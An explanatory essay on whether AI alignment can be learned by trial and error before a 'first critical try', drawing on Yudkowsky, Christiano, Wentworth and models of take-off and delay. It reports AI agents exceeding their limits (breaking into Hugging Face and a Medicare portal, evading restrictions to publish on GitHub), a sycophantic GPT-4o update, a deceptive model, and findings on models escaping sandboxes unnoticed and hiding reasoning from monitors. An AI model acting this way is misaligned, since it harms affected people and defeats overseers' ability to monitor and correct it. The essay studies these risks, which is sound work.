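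The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that almost all of AI's recent breakthroughs have been in mathematics and code, which use highly structured languages and offer huge amounts of specialised training data. He is right that success in these fields is a poor guide to how AI will perform in medicine or economic policy. But it is a better guide to how AI will perform in AI research, which Chan and colleagues describe as mainly digital, with many clear measures of success.

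| Field | What a trial requires | Who has to accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing time | Mathematicians or a proof checker |
| AI research | Computing time, sometimes months of it on many chips | The developer's own staff |
| Commercial software | Computing time and human review | Customers |
| Medicine | Months or years of work on cells, animals and patients | Regulators, doctors and patients |

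AI should therefore speed up the fields at the top of the table long before those at the bottom. The biggest uncertainty about AI research is how much compute its experiments need, and slow adoption in the wider world barely affects that.

### Viruses spread by themselves

Slow trials and slow adoption give people time to prepare, but they don't slow all of AI's effects equally. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help. Companies have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time.

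Design took up little of the time needed to deliver Covid vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but Western countries didn't begin mass vaccination until December. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. Governments could shorten the rest by building factories in advance or accepting riskier trials, but they would have to decide to do so before the next outbreak.

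Attackers face practical obstacles too, since they need a laboratory and materials, and a virus designed on a computer may not work. But they don't need a regulator's approval or the cooperation of millions of people. Rules that keep humans accountable for AI slow down hospitals and vaccine makers, but attackers can ignore those rules.

The imbalance is smaller in cybersecurity, where AI can help find flaws and write repairs. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace there, although organisations can be slow to install repairs. Timing also matters, because defenders start out behind if AI that can help design viruses arrives before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

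### Which forecasts does this weaken?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three predictions that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards.

The need for trials and adoption counts mainly against the third. The two-day route to self-assembling machines looks very unlikely, as does an economy that changes completely within months of the first superintelligence. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. A century of progress in a decade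 is harder to rule out, since better-chosen experiments and automated laboratories could save years.

The need for testing and adoption in the wider world barely affects the first prediction, because AI companies can test and adopt software themselves. It does narrow the second, since an AI that improved mainly through digital trials might far exceed people at mathematics, programming and hacking but still know too little biology to cure an old disease. Chan and colleagues think such uneven progress could give society more time.

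That time is useful only if AI does little harm before the public adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. But in 2026, while OpenAI was still evaluating them, about 1,200 of its internal agents went beyond a test of their hacking skills. They gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

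## Can safety be learned by trial and error if one failure could be final?

OpenAI could learn from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face because both companies survived it, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone or left an AI permanently in control.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It argues that people learned to deal with epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by trial and error, because such disasters happen many times and leave survivors. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

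Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first man-made existential risk. The bomb's builders couldn't safely find out by trying, but they could calculate the answer from existing laboratory measurements of nuclear reactions. Bostrom's rule excludes learning from the catastrophe itself, but people may still learn a lot from smaller experiments. Most of the argument about AI is over how much such experiments can teach.

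### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Sooner or later, someone will run an AI that is capable of killing everyone.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will do so, and nobody will get a second attempt.
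3. Developers can therefore try out their alignment methods only on AI that is too weak to do this.
4. A more capable AI has options that weaker ones lacked, so some problems will first appear at that point, or return after an apparent fix.
5. With today's poor understanding of AI, methods that worked on weaker systems will probably fail in some fatal way on the first dangerous one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review quotes their view that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after", where "before" is when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after" is when it can do both.

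A try is critical if failure would probably prevent another try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) pointed out that an approaching asteroid poses a different problem, which is limited time. If the first rocket misses, people can launch a second as long as there is still time. Yudkowsky thinks AI combines both problems, because several other developers could build something equally dangerous within about two years of the leader. He considers either problem terrible by itself, but he expects that people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

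Some critics doubt that there is a single dividing line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't fit this picture. That is true, but until the last rung, a climber's experience would be the same whether or not the top one explodes. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

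There could also be several critical tries. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks expects some chance of irreversible catastrophe at each new level of capability, until people can hand the problem to AI that will deal with it properly. If there were five such levels, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%. If work on weaker AI halved the risk at every level, the total would fall to about 12%.

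### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of often treating the two claims as the same.

Christiano expected a lot of useful feedback. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test how well they understand what happens inside a neural network. Developers can also keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so their methods never have to work across one huge jump in intelligence. He also expected that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be able to speed up alignment research greatly. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic concerns model capabilities, so it doesn't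 show whether alignment research has kept up.

Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear too late for developers to learn from them by trial and error. His example is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. He argues that if deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, around half of those problems will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they don't, the later problems make no difference because deception alone would be fatal.

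That is a good answer if researchers can tell when they have solved deception. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect, and the detector gives the same reading whether they are gone or hidden.

In 2026 Yudkowsky said that critics had misread him. In *Irretrievability* he accepts that people can learn from weaker AI but denies that they will learn enough. He compares the problem to Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could have reproduced the probe's 11 months in zero gravity. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when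 the engine restarted.

The example shows that careful preparation can fall short, but not how often it does. *A non-review* objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews that came home. One of Yudkowsky's examples, Viking 1, was partly a success. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years before a faulty software update misdirected its antenna and cut off contact.

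Yudkowsky also points out that NASA's engineers had well-tested theories of why a probe should work, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a large AI model thinks. This is a better argument than the spacecraft comparison alone. Christiano agreed that no existing alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thought society had put too little effort into the problem for anyone to know how hard it was. He also thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people shut it down was weak evidence that no such AI is possible.

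### When do lessons from weaker AI carry over?

Experience with a weaker AI is more useful if the dangerous one resembles it. Developers could make this resemblance more likely by building each model much like the last and making it only slightly more capable. A completely new design would waste much of what they had learned. But even an unchanged AI can face a new situation. Yudkowsky points out that lending people ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth the risk.

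Developers also have to be able to see the failures. A power-seeking AI might make a clumsy early attempt to take over, which would warn developers. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to follow. If waiting would raise its chance of success to 95%, it would do better to act now only if its chance of still being in use by then were below about 11% (0.10/0.95). An AI that expected its successors to share its aims would have less reason to hurry, so developers can't count on such a warning.

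Tests are informative only if the AI behaves in them as it would in real use. If an AI passes 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If it recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognises them all, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how it would behave in real use.

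Researchers can also create a problem on purpose before it would arise naturally, for instance by training a weak model to deceive them. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps to the extent that researchers predict which problems will matter, produce them early, and find solutions that still work on a far more capable AI. He thinks doing all of this for every fatal problem would be hard. The task is somewhat smaller if Christiano's reply about deception is right, because some problems may become easy to study once researchers have solved others.

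*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether behaviour can ever reveal what an AI wants. A beaver builds dams over loudspeakers that play the sound of running water, which is good evidence that it wants to stop the noise. But a beaver doesn't know it is in an experiment, and an AI might. The essay suggests isolating copies of an AI and arranging their surroundings so they believe nobody is watching. This would never be perfect, but it would provide some evidence.

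The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring. If developers reward an AI for reporting its own bad intentions, it learns to write reports that sound as if it has searched for them, because a convincing description of a search earns the same reward as a real search. Researchers can look directly at some of what happens inside a model, which makes faking harder, but their methods are still crude.

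### How trial and error could fail slowly

Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error could fail even if AI improved slowly. Engineers normally try a design and fix what goes wrong, which works only if they can see the problem.

He was especially critical of training an AI on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose an AI has 100 bad habits and the raters can notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the AI is much better than before, but the raters can't see the ten that remain. If training only makes 20 of the 90 harder to notice instead of removing them, 30 bad habits remain and the AI looks just as good to the raters.

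Other failures go unseen because nobody looks for them in the right place. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but testing it in an engine could not reveal that it would damage people's brains. That became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. A reader objected that the inventors knew lead was harmful and sold it anyway for profit. Workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning by 1924, so the example illustrates people ignoring a danger at least as much as failing to see one.

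Trial and error also improves whatever people measure, which may differ from what they want. The police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and the statistics look the same either way. Wentworth took this argument from Christiano, who had described a future in which AI gets better at raising profits, approval ratings and other measures while people gradually lose any real influence. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

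Wentworth concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that companies miss, because companies already fix the ones their customers and engineers notice. Critics answered that trial and error rarely succeeds or fails completely. There could be many cases in between, where ordinary product development would not make AI safe but extra research on human feedback would. Wentworth thought such cases were too rare to matter, but he had no data to show this, and he seems too confident about a technology that nobody has built yet.

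Another reader pointed out that society also learns by trial and error. A company that hides its problems eventually goes bankrupt, a bad government loses an election or a war, and their people move to better organisations. This has worked well for a long time, but it requires competitors and survivors. A singleton would have no competitors, and an AI that had seized control would not go bankrupt.

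*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* roughly estimates the odds of avoiding doom if developers watch an AI obsessively and try to improve it step by step. In this scenario, the AI mostly accepts correction and has thousands of copies that each think about as well as a very clever person. The essay puts the chance of doom at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what the developers should be aiming for. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

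The 11% chance of success depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. If the same careless projects tended to fall to all three, the chance could be as high as 30% with the same estimates. The author offered the numbers as thinking out loud and would consider the project reckless anyway. Wentworth was sure that it would fail, but an 11% chance of success is far from certain failure, even though it is too low to justify trying.

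### How many rounds of learning are there?

The AI Futures Project expects take-off to last 18 months. If each round of training, testing and correction takes three months, that allows six rounds, while a three-month take-off allows only one. If AI became able to seize control 12 months into the longer take-off, only four of the six rounds would come before the first critical try.

The problem also changes as AI improves. Suppose developers start with ten alignment problems, rising capability adds another 12 at a steady rate over the take-off, and each round of trial and error can solve up to four. The critical try, where failure could be final, comes at the end of the take-off.

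| Take-off | Length of a round | Complete rounds | Problems left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3 months | 6 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 | 18 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 | 10 |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 6 | 0 |
| 18 months, with two problems that no test reveals | 3 months | 6 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the outcome depends on the speed of safety research relative to AI progress. A three-month take-off is no worse than an 18-month one if safety research is also six times as fast. The outcome also depends on how quickly new problems appear. If rising capability added 24 problems instead of 12, developers in the 18-month take-off would solve four in every round while four new ones appeared, so they would still have ten at the end.

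Christiano hopes that AI will speed up safety research, which would shorten each round of trial and error. But AI can't shorten every part of a round equally. Suppose a three-month round consists of two months of training and one month of testing and analysis. If AI made the testing and analysis instantaneous, an 18-month take-off would allow nine rounds instead of six, but a three-month take-off would still allow only one complete round.

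Safety research might also speed up AI itself. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that anyone who understands an AI well enough to control its aims will also see how to make it more capable. If a discovery halved the length of each round but also shortened the take-off from 18 months to nine, there would still be only six rounds, and alignment would keep lagging behind capability. How often this happens depends on the research, since a better test for deception presumably improves capability less than a better theory of how AI learns.

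A longer take-off doesn't always give developers more rounds of trial and error. Suppose AI needs six generations to go from human level to superintelligence. If each generation takes three months, the take-off lasts 18 months. If slower training runs stretch each generation to six months, it lasts three years, but developers still see only six new generations. The extra time lets them study each model more thoroughly, which might reveal problems that a shorter test would miss. Limits on compute may therefore improve safety less than the longer take-off would lead us to expect, especially if safety tests need the same scarce chips.

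Developers benefit more from a delay if they decide in advance how to use it. The slowdown of a few months in the happier ending of *AI 2027* is enough for perhaps one more three-month round. In the imaginary take-off with one round, a second round would reduce the number of remaining problems from 18 to 14.

### Is speed the real problem?

Trial and error can fail even without a fast take-off. The vapour in Mars Observer's pipes built up over 11 months, but the engineers couldn't fix it because they didn't know it was there. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades. If an AI's worst faults appear only when it can seize control, developers could spend ten years testing weaker models and still fail when a model reaches that point. Wentworth thinks extra time for this kind of testing soon stops helping, because developers find the visible problems early and then keep missing the others. He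 expects time spent on mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI to help more.

A fast take-off can leave room for trial and error. Suppose an AI goes from human level to far beyond it at mathematics and programming within three months, but its developer can still see what it is doing and switch it off. The developer could then learn from a serious alignment failure in the fourth month. The same failure could be final if the AI had already copied itself onto computers that the developer didn't control.

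A commenter on *Irretrievability* described the general problem in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. People lose control of a system when it drifts off course faster than they can correct it. By this standard, even a slow drift leads to loss of control if nobody can see it or the means of correction has stopped working. Viking 1 was lost as soon as it could no longer receive instructions from Earth, although nothing else about it was changing quickly.

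Speed still makes failure more likely. It leaves fewer rounds of trial and error, and Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capability to expose many problems at about the same time. A developer with a week to deal with five new problems may have to choose which to investigate, and might not learn that it chose badly until it is too late. Slower progress would also give governments and outside researchers more time to check the developer's work.

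But the extra time helps only if developers use it for safety. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so neither customers nor ordinary engineering will force them to solve it. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but did not much affect the scientific one. A company that has six rounds could use all of them to fix the faults its customers complain about.

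## Do developers find and fix failures in time?

OpenAI expects feedback from real use to make AI safer as well as more popular. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company wrote that it used to imagine human-level AI arriving in one leap. If that were so, developers could prepare only by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

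In an earlier statement of its plans, OpenAI said its reason for releasing weaker versions first was to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Yudkowsky expects such a scenario at the first critical try.

In its 2025 post, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and says it might limit a risky model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had made. It also combines several safeguards, such as training, monitoring and security, so that a failure does harm only if it gets past all of them. If three safeguards each independently miss one failure in ten, one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But if none of the three can detect 1% of failures, at least ten in a thousand get through, however well the safeguards work on the rest.

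### Who has to prove what?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to the post's account of GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full version of that language model in 2019 because it feared misuse, and the post treats this as caution that made sense when people expected a leap. Brundage replied that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He argued that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that this approach didn't depend on expecting a leap.

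Brundage worried that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. This is a serious problem for iterative deployment in particular, because much of the evidence comes from releasing the model. A company that demands such evidence before delaying a release will nearly always go ahead.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

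MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay that gives only its author's views, raises the more basic objection that continuous progress can still be very fast. In its post, OpenAI expects the future to differ from today more than today differs from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. A developer could foresee these changes and still not have time to learn from them.

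The essay also argues that uncertainty is not a reason to carry on. People can test theories against what they have already observed, without running an experiment that might kill everyone. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to solve alignment, but admits that this is unproven. The essay argues that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe, and that a company taking this gamble should have to show that it is safe.

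Brundage supports iterative deployment and wants it done carefully, so a company could satisfy him without changing its basic strategy. To meet MIRI's standard, companies would have to stop developing superintelligence for now, since nobody can supply the proof it requires. How reasonable such a halt seems depends partly on whether companies notice failures while they are still small, and OpenAI's record offers some evidence on that.

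### Four failures at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people. By OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Users noticed within days, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the model had done well on standard tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Afterwards it added one, and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

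OpenAI fixed this quickly because the fault was obvious and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. With so many users, a great many people also received bad advice before the fix, and nobody knows how many followed it. Wentworth had warned about this kind of failure, in which an AI learns to please the people who rate it.

OpenAI caught the next failure before any public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. The model had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and published them on GitHub, as part of a public contest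 to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Although OpenAI soon closed the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One action they missed was a command that would have shut down every process the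 model had permission to stop, but it timed out before doing anything.

OpenAI then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is a short trial. If it lasted six weeks, a model that caused a serious incident every two weeks on average would have about a 5% chance of causing none. Even so, this case supports OpenAI's doctrine better than the other three, because a small, monitored trial revealed faults that the tests had missed.

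Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and there is no public record of harm from the one it shelved. The decision partly answers Brundage, since OpenAI gave up a planned release without waiting for harm outside the company. But developers can use tests to stop only the models whose faults the tests reveal, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had passed its tests.

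News of the fourth failure took much longer to reach the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government began planning tougher rules for AI.

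Three months is about as long as a full round of training, testing and correction. During that time, nobody told the portal's operators about the breach, so they couldn't look for damage or fix the weakness. If the agent had done something worse, the delay could have mattered far more than the original failure.

Other organisations have found failures late too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases in July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting records for METR. By then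 the company had newer and stronger models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, had a similar accident. Agents in one of its hacking tests went beyond their task and took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI had resumed most of the paused tests by October.

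### Are failures staying visible?

A developer can correct only the failures that somebody notices. Companies often monitor an AI agent by having a second AI read the agent's actions and the written reasoning in which it plans them. This worked well on OpenAI's long-running model, which wrote openly that it was trying to get around a security check.

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties this method relies on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

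One reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though keeping this up over tens of thousands of words is difficult for them.

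AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with the safeguards switched off.

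These models were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not how often they would do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and OpenAI's research supports this view. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better initial training helps models reason without writing, while later training can give them more control over what they write. They expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models get more intelligent.

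Monitoring systems also have more ordinary flaws. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for the company. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affect its working safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. Here trial and error improved a safeguard without an accident happening first.

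METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

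If models have done little damage mainly because they couldn't do more, their record is poor evidence of how much damage stronger models would do. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, so the company can't rely for long on limited capability to prevent damage.

### What happens inside the company

AI companies increasingly learn from models that the public hasn't seen. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

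Trying a model internally first exposes fewer people to its faults and lets the developer withdraw it at once, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. But it also means fewer people are looking for the faults. Suppose a serious fault appears once in a million sessions. With 100 million public sessions a day, it would appear about 100 times a day, and somebody would soon complain. With 100,000 internal sessions a day, it would appear about once every ten days, perhaps while an agent was working overnight with nobody watching.

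Failures inside a company can also be more dangerous. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal agent may have access to the code for the next model or to the systems that monitor other agents. Developers can't learn from public use how a model behaves with that kind of access, so they need to learn from internal use as well.

The company also decides what outsiders find out. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give a committee of British MPs the full version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In the refusal letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, repeated the company's worry about helping rivals but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The worry is reasonable, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to find and fix failures, but it would also justify keeping almost any important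 finding secret.

Companies' own rules don't necessarily cover internal use either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's complaint that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks contains nothing binding on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI argued for iterative deployment partly on the grounds that it would give society time to adapt. When a company tries out a model internally, only that company learns from it. Governments may first see the model months later, after it has helped build the next one.

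### Would a waiting period help?

Amodei wants the law to slow this process down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. His other proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the company.

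Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait would let testers examine a model before it could influence its successor. A model with hidden aims couldn't pass them on during that time. But a fixed period doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the problem, and somebody needs the power to extend it if the tests go badly. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company had started using the model early, which is a good reason to also place evaluators inside the company.

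Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's model of take-off. Stopping research for 60 days in each of six generations would delay superintelligence by 360 days. The delay in the model is about a third of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. A delay of 126 days allows one more three-month round of learning, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

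Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day version almost absurdly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe option is to stop.

### How much safety does extra time buy?

The value of a delay depends on how quickly safety research turns time into protection. The economist Li Gan built a model around this unknown. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the chance of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is

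λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′] e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and F′ is how fast it rises. The function h is the danger of using a model of that capability, which adds up month by month. The function k is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Going slowly therefore means using each dangerous model for longer, but having more safety knowledge when the next one arrives.

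Gan takes most of the important numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, take-off lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a rival close behind limits any delay to 12 months. A regulator also caps three companies' combined hazard at about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so it would have to halve nearly six times. Even if all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the cap would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

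Gan's main policy is for the company to learn first by spending a year using all its compute for safety research, then follow its original development schedule a year late. Since compute doubles every six months, the same development work would then need only an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. This meets both limits as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and even at that level it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily.

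Putting Gould and Bostock's delays into Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much the waiting periods might reduce the risk. The table assumes that the whole delay comes at the start of take-off, that the company spends its usual 5% of compute on safety, and that the risk at full speed is 75% in both columns.

| Policy | Delay | Chance of catastrophe | With safety research half as productive |
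|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75% | 75% |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 71% | 73% |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 62% | 69% |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 40% | 57% |

The 40% is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to that level, but nobody has measured their effect. To calculate how productive safety research must be, Gan treated the rules as a one-year pause. Other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe much lower, at 5% to 25%.

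A more doubtful assumption is that everything researchers learn from early AI models protects them equally well against later ones. Yudkowsky would reject this, and AISI's findings give some reason to doubt it, because methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning may work less well on its successors. If so, the last two columns overstate how much delay helps. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends when take-off ends.

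### Waiting while rivals catch up

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

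A second model supports part of each position. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has fewer of these ideas left to use as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader can therefore pause for longer than the length of its lead before the rival catches up. But some limits on the leader alone raise the total risk, because they let the rival catch up late in the take-off, when AI is most dangerous.

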